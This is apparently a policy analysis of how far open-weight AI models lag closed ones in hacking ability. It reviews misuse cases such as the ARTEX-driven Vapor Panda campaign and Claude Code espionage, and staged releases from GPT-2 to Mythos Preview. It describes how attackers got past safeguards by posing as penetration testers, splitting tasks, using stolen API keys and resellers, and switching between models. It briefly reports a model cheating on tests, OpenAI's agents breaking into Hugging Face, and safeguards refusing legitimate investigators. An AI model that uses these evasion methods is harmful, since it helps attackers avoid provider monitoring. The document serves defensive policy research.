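According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI overtook Kimi K3 in August with GLM-5.3 and held back the model's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, then tested the model and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that it can build complete attacks without human help. About five months earlier, they had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated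 attacks of this kind.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The leading models in the July assessment succeeded far more often, on 20 of 41 tasks. The two sets of results may come from different models and test set-ups, so they should not be combined into one ranking. Even so, no open model in the July assessment achieved arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task, and an open model did so within about two months.

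Broader tests place GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as high on the hacking version of Epoch AI's index as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes this as Irregular's strongest result for an open model. Irregular first saw similar progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

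Irregular also found that some scores are less trustworthy because models remember code from training. When GLM-5.3 looked for flaws planted in public software, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so this does not necessarily make the lag look shorter, but both kinds of model may be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software.

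Attackers can also exploit flaws that developers have already found. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive it in an update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 turned unreleased fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Defenders therefore have to shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it, even if open models remain months behind closed ones at finding flaws.

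On some tasks the lag may have disappeared. In November 2026 the security company A Security tested two open and five closed models on websites it had built with hidden flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, found 93% and 86% of the flaws per run. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%. But the company tested no Anthropic model, and it ran every model inside its own commercial hacking system, which may have made up for weaknesses in some of them.

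In the most recent general figures, from December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed model it matched and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 5.7 months, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a general lag of 4.4 months from METR's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

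| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson | General ability, to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | General ability, two sets of tests | 4 months, and up to 8 |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
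| Raschka | Two open models, December 2026 | 3 and 6 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Nearly all detailed work on harmful skills is about hacking. None of these estimates covers how long open models take to match closed ones at helping with biological weapons, where defenders would need the extra time most.

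### Downloads and copies

A published model does not automatically reach many people. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI found that in the model's first month, people downloaded it from Hugging Face only a tenth as often as they had DeepSeek's R1, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss.

However, download counts are a poor measure of the opportunity for misuse. One company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, an automated system may download it many times, and a criminal group needs only one copy. Popularity matters more for casual users, because a widely used model attracts more people who remove its refusals and post the modified version.

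Many people use open models through a host. Tom's Hardware reports that in August, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were open-weight. A host can ban a customer, but the customer can move to another host that serves the same model, or rent hardware and run a private copy.

### Hardware as a remaining barrier

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot published them in a compressed form that takes up about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per weight. Downloading them at one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours.

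Running the model is harder. Tom's Hardware reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips to run Kimi K3, and several groups of chips to serve many customers. An attacker running the model privately would therefore probably need fewer than the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends. Eight chips still cost far more than a casual user could afford, but an organised group could rent them.

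People who must use cheaper hardware face a longer lag. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored about 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models from up to a year earlier. A casual user with a home computer may have to wait a year for a capability that a well-funded group can run privately after four to seven months.

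Small models can already do some damage. Kumari describes an Anthropic experiment in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, was given public information about two known flaws and combined them into a working attack. The attack took eight hours to build, cost $20.40, and required 20 minutes of a person's attention.

### What a short lag does to each control

The lag between closed and open models limits what one developer can achieve by withholding its weights. Suppose selected defenders need six months on average to turn access into protection, and those not yet finished have the same chance of finishing each month. Then 81% finish within ten months, 69% within seven and 49% within four. If the lag fell from the upper to the lower end of UK AISI's 2025 and 2026 estimates, many more defenders would therefore be unprepared when an open model catches up.

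Cancelling the training run has the same limit, because the open model may arrive anyway. Suppose a developer could finish a closed model in January, a rival will finish an equal one in March, and an open model will match both in July. If the first developer finishes its model and withholds the weights, the public gets the capability in July. If it cancels, the date is still July if the open developer learns nothing from closed models, or September if the open developer always follows the first closed model by six months. In this example, cancelling delays the open model by at most two months. It also leaves one fewer set of weights to steal, although a thief could steal the rival's from March.

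It is uncertain how much open developers depend on closed models. A US official alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a closed model's outputs. If such copying is common, stopping the leading closed developers at the same time could delay open models considerably. Measurements of the lag cannot settle this, because they all come from a period when closed developers kept training models and selling access to them.

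A cap on training computation would also have to be low to stop open models directly. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, and, more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index, with about an eleventh of the computation. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would have forbidden GPT-5 but allowed Kimi K2.5.

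Even a short delay has some value. If closed developers always withhold their best weights, people who rely on open models stay several months behind with each new generation, and defenders with access to the closed models get a head start of that length each time.

### If fewer developers publish

UK AISI expects the future lag to depend on training costs, open developers' access to computing power, and whether they keep publishing their weights. Some developers already publish the weights of only some of their models. Alibaba, for example, published a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service in 2026.

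If one developer decides to withhold its model weights, the lag may grow only slightly. Without GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, people who wanted an open model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 would probably have had to wait for Kimi K3. That would have lengthened their wait by about six weeks, from about 4.3 months to 5.7. The delay would have been longer if Moonshot had also withheld Kimi K3.

One developer's decision to publish a model's weights can by itself shorten the lag much more. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as a hosted service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Kimi K2.6, released twelve days after Muse Spark, scored 151.6, a level that closed models had passed by November 2025. On these scores, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have cut the lag from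 about five months to two.

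## Reports of misuse with open and closed models

People who misuse models consider price, how often a model refuses, and whether anyone will notice what they are doing, so they do not always pick the most capable model they can get. Known cases give some evidence of which models they choose, and of whether withholding the weights or stopping the training run would have prevented the harm.

### Early misuse of open models

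In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model whose weights EleutherAI had published. He trained it on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful and extremist board on the anonymous forum 4chan. He let the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post there on its own without telling other users it was a program, and he published its weights on Hugging Face. The model mostly added offensive text to a board already full of it, but Kilcher had also experimented on people without their consent. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he did.

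Kilcher announced GPT-4chan himself, so nobody had to detect the misuse. Hugging Face restricted and later disabled access to the model. A limit on large training runs would not have covered Kilcher's fine-tuning. Controls on training or release could have prevented GPT-4chan only by keeping GPT-J from him, which would also have kept it from everyone who used it harmlessly.

Offenders have done far more serious harm with open image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse imagery online, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such imagery with these models on their own computers. Its analysts found the images on a forum where offenders shared them, so the evidence does not cover offenders who kept their images private.

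Many image models run on a home computer, so hardware costs do little to limit casual users. Giving defenders a head start would not help much either, because no patch can protect a child from someone making abusive images of them. Withholding these models or never training them could have stopped offenders who lacked the skill and money to train their own, provided no other developer published a similar model.

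### The Vapor Panda attacks

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that an espionage group linked to China had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" (large language model) as the models the group used.

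The group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, ran these models through ARTEX, a free program for testing the security of computer systems. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX has no model of its own. It gives a language model tools, a shared record of its findings, and a planner that divides an attack among several AI agents. A person remained in control and gave the agents instructions in Chinese.

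CrowdStrike learned much of this because the server controlling the attacks at times accidentally exposed the group's tools, target files and transcripts of the agents' work, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The article also notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or victim.

The number of successful attacks is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, while *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports 140 compromised targets. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the larger figure includes intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be from about 5% to 70%.

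AI mainly made the attackers faster. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person attacking a system by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, since ARTEX works partly by trial and error. CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, attributed the speed to agents that pursued several lines of attack at once and changed course when one failed. One operator could therefore try more methods against more targets, but the methods were familiar. The security company Mandiant found that attackers using ARTEX still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

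It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights itself or sent requests to a hosted service. ARTEX can use any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, including common programs for running downloaded models, such as vLLM. The word "commercial" suggests a hosted service, but it could also describe a company's published weights.

Whether the group used a hosted service or ran a private copy matters for release control. If it used a hosted service, the host could have examined the requests and closed the account. The agents that planned one of the intrusions processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input, an average of almost 1,500 a second even over the full 11 days. If the group ran a private copy, no host had records of the requests. The case is therefore good evidence that a capable attacker chose an open-weight model, but weak evidence that publishing the weights made the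 attacks possible.

### Why attackers choose DeepSeek

The FBI found the same preference when it examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports the bureau's explanation that the models are capable enough, are cheap, and show no obvious safeguards when the user presents an attack as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system).

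TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, came to a similar view from scripts and logs of hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. Its researchers say in The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks* that Kimi K3 is more powerful than DeepSeek's models, but that they had not yet recorded an incident involving it. They think it costs hackers too much to run. They also say hackers want Western models, but that getting past those models' safeguards takes much more effort.

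Most of these reasons would also apply to a cheap closed model with weak safeguards. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private but offered the same price and safeguards, many of these attackers could probably still have used its service. The weights matter more to attackers who want to customise a model or keep their requests private. Ding and Anderson, two journalists who reported on Chinese developers in November 2026, note that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. Publishing the weights may also lower the price, because several hosts can compete to offer the same model.

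Withholding a frontier model would have done little to stop attackers who were content with a cheaper one. Cancelling its training would have done little more, unless DeepSeek's models depended on its outputs.

Some Chinese developers have begun to reduce their models' hacking capabilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent did so with Hy4 before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing material on hacking from the training data a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though not a complete solution. Filtering the data this way would not affect the DeepSeek models that attackers already use.

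ARTEX shows that a published tool is hard to withdraw. Its developer removed the code from GitHub in October because of the misuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

### Attackers who combine models

Many cases are hard to classify as misuse of either open or closed models. Deepwatch, a security company, described a campaign against government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The attackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run commands. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek to look for targets and start attacks without human intervention. The attacker had also set up several other models, including Qwen.

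In South Korea, an attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents to attack three banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so its presence in an attack does not by itself prove that a Claude model was used.

An attacker with several models can use each for the tasks it does well or doesn't refuse. A closed model that refuses to write an exploit may still help with ordinary programming, and the attacker can use an open model for the exploit. Banning the attacker from one service then leaves the other models available.

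### What monitoring and bans achieved

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers pretended to be doing defensive tests for a security firm and split their work into tasks that looked harmless. According to an account reproduced by VUB, a university in Brussels, the campaign was discovered in mid-September 2025, and the attackers used AI to carry out the attacks as well as for advice.

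Anthropic had a record of the requests because the attackers used its hosted service. It traced the operation over about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. Monitoring ended this use of Claude and warned other defenders, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. A ban cannot recover information the attackers have already taken or stop them from using another company's model.

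Vapor Panda's campaign, which mostly used DeepSeek, began about thirteen months after Anthropic's discovery. This is longer than the lag of 4 to 7 months that UK AISI estimated for hacking ability, but it does not measure how long attackers had to wait, because other groups were already using ARTEX in August 2026 and earlier attacks with open models may have gone unnoticed. Attackers also needed software like ARTEX, which its developer first published in July 2026.

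Anthropic's 2026 disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" is less informative. It does not establish that anyone meant to build a weapon or came close to doing so. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. Reporting the accounts may have achieved more than banning them, because the authorities can investigate a person who moves to another model. How much an open model would help that person depends on their skill, and the 2025 trial with novices provides no evidence about trained biologists.

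### What account controls miss

In one known case, outsiders discovered misuse of a closed model because the attacker was careless. A small Chinese company that sold hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. After taking a think tank employee's encrypted message database, the company's staff asked the chatbot for help with a program to decrypt it. The Business Times reports that researchers found the evidence on a public shared drive containing thousands of the company's screenshots. OpenAI did not answer questions about the case, so it is unclear whether its monitoring had caught the misuse.

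Attackers can also use someone else's account. Customers' software identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, which works much like a password. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole these keys from poorly protected applications, tested them and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to pay for the model requests they needed to steal more. Amazon discovered the campaign when the agents attacked its decoy systems and sent those systems records of their own work. Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November 2026, after about a month.

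When an attacker uses a stolen key, the request at first appears to come from an established customer. If the host closes the account, it also cuts off the victim of the theft, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key. Stolen keys therefore weaken monitoring, but the host can still look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model.

Resellers also hide users from the host. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented services that openly resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Anthropic may then see many people as a single account, which makes it harder to notice if one of them is planning an attack. If Anthropic bans a reseller, the reseller's customers can go to another.

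People steal keys and use resellers to get models they cannot easily access otherwise. This supports TeamT5's account of the demand for Western models, though resellers also have many ordinary customers looking for a discount.

### Whether either control would have prevented these cases

The following table gives a rough judgement for each case. It assumes that everything else stayed the same, including the other models available.

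| Case | If the developer had withheld the weights | If the developer had never trained the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, made from GPT-J | Prevented, unless Kilcher found a similar open model | The same |
| Abuse imagery from open image models | Harder for most offenders, unless they found a similar open model | The same |
| Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek | Little effect if the group used a hosted service with weak safeguards | The group would have needed another model |
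| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | No effect, because Anthropic already withheld them | The group would have needed another model |
| Use of Claude relevant to biological weapons, 2026 | No effect, because Anthropic already withheld them | The users would have needed another model |
| Use of closed models with stolen keys | No effect, because the developers already withheld them | The attackers would have needed another model |

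The cases involving Claude show that people can misuse a hosted model even when its weights are withheld. Someone who favours training control could count these cases as support, since nobody can misuse a model that was never trained. But release control also covers who may use a hosted service. Anthropic could have offered Claude only to vetted customers, as it did with Mythos Preview. That would have stopped many of the same people without cancelling the training run, though Anthropic would also have lost most of its customers.

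None of these cases involved stolen weights, so they give little direct support to the main argument for controlling training. However, a successful thief would have good reason to conceal the theft.

### When safeguards block defenders

Safeguards on closed models can also stop honest people. CBS News reports that models including Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse-engineering when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could use open-weight models instead without first convincing another company that its purpose was legitimate.

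Attackers and investigators often need to ask a model the same questions. In 2025 attackers got help from Claude by pretending to test a client's defences, while Hugging Face could not get help with a real investigation. A developer that makes its filter stricter to stop more attackers will also refuse more people like the Hugging Face investigators. Knowing who the customer is helps the developer tell the two groups apart, but stolen keys and resellers make that information less reliable.

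The case supports an argument in the July letter from more than 70 companies, which said that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. But the case does not show that defenders need the weights of every new model. A developer could give verified investigators a version with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face might then not have needed an open model, if it had applied before the attack or the developer could approve it within hours. Smaller organisations are less likely to have arranged such access in advance.

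Open weights were a practical alternative for Hugging Face partly because the company specialises in AI models. A small business might have to hire a security firm that uses open-weight models.

Cancelling the closed models would not have harmed this investigation further, because they had already refused to help. A limit on training that also stopped open-model developers could have left Hugging Face without a suitable model.

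### Why case counts cannot rank open and closed models

People sometimes compare the number of reported misuses of closed models with the number for open ones. The comparison is misleading because outsiders have very different chances of learning about each kind of misuse. A rough formula is

reported cases = actual cases × chance that someone discovers the misuse, identifies the model and reports it.

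Suppose attackers misuse hosted models 100 times and private copies of open models 400 times. If investigators identify and report 20% of the hosted cases and 2% of the private ones, the published counts will be 20 and 8. Misuse of hosted models will then appear 2.5 times as common as misuse of private copies, when it is actually a quarter as common. Nobody knows the actual reporting rates, so the published counts can't be corrected.

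The difference arises mainly because providers have records only of hosted use. An investigator who examines a victim's computer may not be able to tell which model the attackers used. In attacks on educational institutions that the security company Kaspersky investigated, the language model ran on the attackers' own server. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the software on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. TeamT5's researchers also say they cannot always identify the model.

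Hosts also differ in how hard they look for misuse and how much they publish. A company that never examines its customers' requests has nothing to disclose, so a long list of disclosures may reflect good monitoring. Commercial interests may also influence what companies publish. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of attack it described. These interests do not make their findings false, but they are a good reason to seek confirmation from victims or governments.

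Outside investigators mostly find attackers who make mistakes. Vapor Panda left its server exposed, the hacking company left its screenshots on a public drive, and the API key thieves sent their records to Amazon's decoys. ARTEX users are also unusually easy to find. The program leaves its name in files and accounts, and researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet by early November 2026. The FBI's finding that DeepSeek dominates therefore applies only to the ARTEX users it could examine, and more careful attackers may prefer other models.

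Even a rise in reported cases is hard to interpret. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that it had observed about 45 attacks using AI agents in September 2026 and 126 so far in October. Attackers may have become much more active, but investigators had also just learned how to recognise ARTEX.

Computers seized by police could provide better evidence, because they may show which models an attacker used and whether the attacker had downloaded the weights. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records and used ARTEX in most of the attacks. If police published which models they found in many such cases, researchers could compare open and closed models without relying on the hosts' records, but only among attackers who had been caught.

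## The record of staged and selective release since GPT-2

A staged release is easier to judge than a single case of misuse because the developer usually announces what it is waiting for, and outsiders can see when the wait ends. Since 2019, developers have held back larger versions of a model, limited access to approved users, and restricted a model's most dangerous capabilities. They had already trained the model each time, so these cases show what release control can do once the weights exist.

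### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions but published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published the rest over the next nine months.

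| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version published | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a detector |

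According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped that releasing GPT-2 in stages would give it time to test the model for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt. OpenAI also used what it learned from each version when deciding about the next.

OpenAI staged only the release of GPT-2, so the largest version had already been trained by February 2019 and could have been stolen. A developer could also stage training by publishing a small model, watching how people use it, and only then deciding whether to train a larger one.

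### How convincing the text was, and how detectable

OpenAI let four research organisations study the unpublished versions of GPT-2, either by giving them a copy under a legal agreement or by letting them generate text through a secure interface.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They had each of the three larger versions continue a real New York Times article 20 times, and kept the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-weight version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The rate was about 75% for the two largest versions, statistically similar to the rate for real articles.

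Hand-picking the best stories hid how often the model wrote bad ones, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with an automated process. OpenAI reports average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-weight version, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. The largest version was nearly twice the size of the one before it but scored only 0.19 points higher, which made OpenAI more willing to publish it. Solaiman and colleagues explain that larger versions mainly made fewer factual errors. Readers often noticed errors but excused them if the story seemed plausible.

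GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably, especially when it came from the largest version. A simple detector, tested on equal numbers of samples from GPT-2 and the web, classified 88% correctly for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would get 50%. The detector did much better when GPT-2 was limited to its 40 most likely options for each word, but a propagandist could avoid that setting. The stronger detector that OpenAI published in November was right about 95% of the time.

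Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website that checks every post. Suppose a million posts include 10,000 by GPT-2, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about 84% of the posts it flags were written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time.

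Fine-tuning made detection harder still. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, and each model produced ideologically consistent text. An existing detector caught little of their output. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason for suspicion.

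OpenAI therefore knew much more about GPT-2 in November than in February, and it could warn people to be more sceptical of what they read. But websites still had no reliable defence to install when the largest version came out.

### The replications

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model that month, partly to show that it was possible. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000.

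Other groups released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The final three months of waiting made little difference to anyone who could download and run the students' model.

The replications also show that cancelling GPT-2's training would have prevented little once OpenAI had described the model's design. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that motivated people could replicate the results even if OpenAI published nothing more. Not training GPT-2 might have delayed others longer if OpenAI had also kept the design secret, because they would have had neither a method to copy nor proof that it worked.

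### Two explanations for the lack of misuse

OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there discussed misusing GPT-2 and a few made explicit plans, but that OpenAI found no direct misuse. The discussions declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skill, and that these people were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan their work on public forums, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

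One explanation is that staging worked. Casual misusers had only the weaker versions while public interest was highest, and many had lost interest by November. Readers and websites had also heard the warnings by then.

The other explanation is that staging was unnecessary. People could already write spam and propaganda cheaply, and GPT-2 needed so much human supervision that it may have saved them little work.

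Observers would probably see no misuse whether staged release worked or was unnecessary, so seeing none hardly helps them choose between the two explanations. Suppose an observer initially thinks the explanations equally likely, and expects a 90% chance of seeing no misuse if staging worked and a 95% chance if it was unnecessary. After seeing no misuse, the observer should put the probability that staging was unnecessary at 0.95 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 51%.

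The events after each stage are more informative. If the delay had prevented much misuse, some should have appeared after August, when OpenAI published a version almost as convincing as the largest. OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, and the full release did not lead to the surge of machine-written disinformation that some people feared. This suggests that GPT-2 was not dangerous enough for the delay to matter much. A defender of staging can reply that people had adapted by then, as OpenAI had hoped.

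The delay also did little harm. Most researchers waited nine months for the largest version of GPT-2, but they had smaller ones to work with. A short delay can therefore be a sensible precaution when a model's danger is uncertain, even if the danger later turns out to be small.

### LLaMA and the problem with copies

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with about 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta restricted who could get the weights rather than staggering their release over time. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply, and Meta decided case by case whether to grant access. The licence forbade commercial use. The restriction was meant to support research while limiting misuse, not to give people time to prepare defences.

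Meta's restrictions on who could download the LLaMA weights lasted a week. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a file-sharing link on the forum 4chan that let users download the weights from one another. On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and it did, but private copies remained. In July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Meta had to trust every recipient to keep the file private and secure. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

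1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 4% with four recipients, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. The real risks are not independent or equal, but the chance still rises quickly with the number of people who hold a copy. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that adding research partners makes premature release through hacks and leaks more likely. OpenAI had only four partners, and some may have used the interface instead of holding a copy.

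Hosted access limits the damage from each untrustworthy user. Someone who shares a password lets another person use the model until the host notices and closes the account, whereas someone who shares the weights lets anyone use it indefinitely. A host with secure servers can therefore serve thousands of approved users with less risk than Meta took by giving out copies. However, some research requires the weights themselves.

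LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta decided to restrict them, which supports the argument that only weights that were never made are certain not to leak. But Meta could have avoided this leak without cancelling the training run, by hosting the model. The case is therefore better evidence about the danger of distributing copies than about the security of weights that never leave a developer's servers.

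### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Willison, a software developer, supported the restriction in a comment published that day, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He noted that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

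*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, June 2026) announced that the programme was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme directly reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Its indirect reach was wider, because a partner that fixes a popular program protects everyone who installs the update.

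Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to staged releases. The proposal concerned outside auditors, who might hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer could end their access. Glasswing partners have the same reason to avoid criticizing the model, so their praise is weaker evidence than criticism from people who do not depend on Anthropic.

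### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks, reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them in the two most serious categories. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

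Mozilla's result is the clearest sign of a benefit to defenders. It includes repairs as well as discoveries, and the comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests that the model already available to the public could not have found many of the flaws. However, Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the difference.

Later totals are larger but less informative. *Anthropic liberta o Claude Mythos após descobrir mais de 129 mil falhas*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reports that partners found more than 129,000 flaws from April to July. Anthropic based the number on replies from some of the partners and estimated that the true total was at least five times higher. The article does not give the number of flaws that partners fixed, and attackers can still exploit any that remain unfixed.

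### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic itself also searched open-source software for flaws and reported them to the software's maintainers, many of them volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies Anthropic's public figures for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November, so the two can be compared. The November figures cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

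| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
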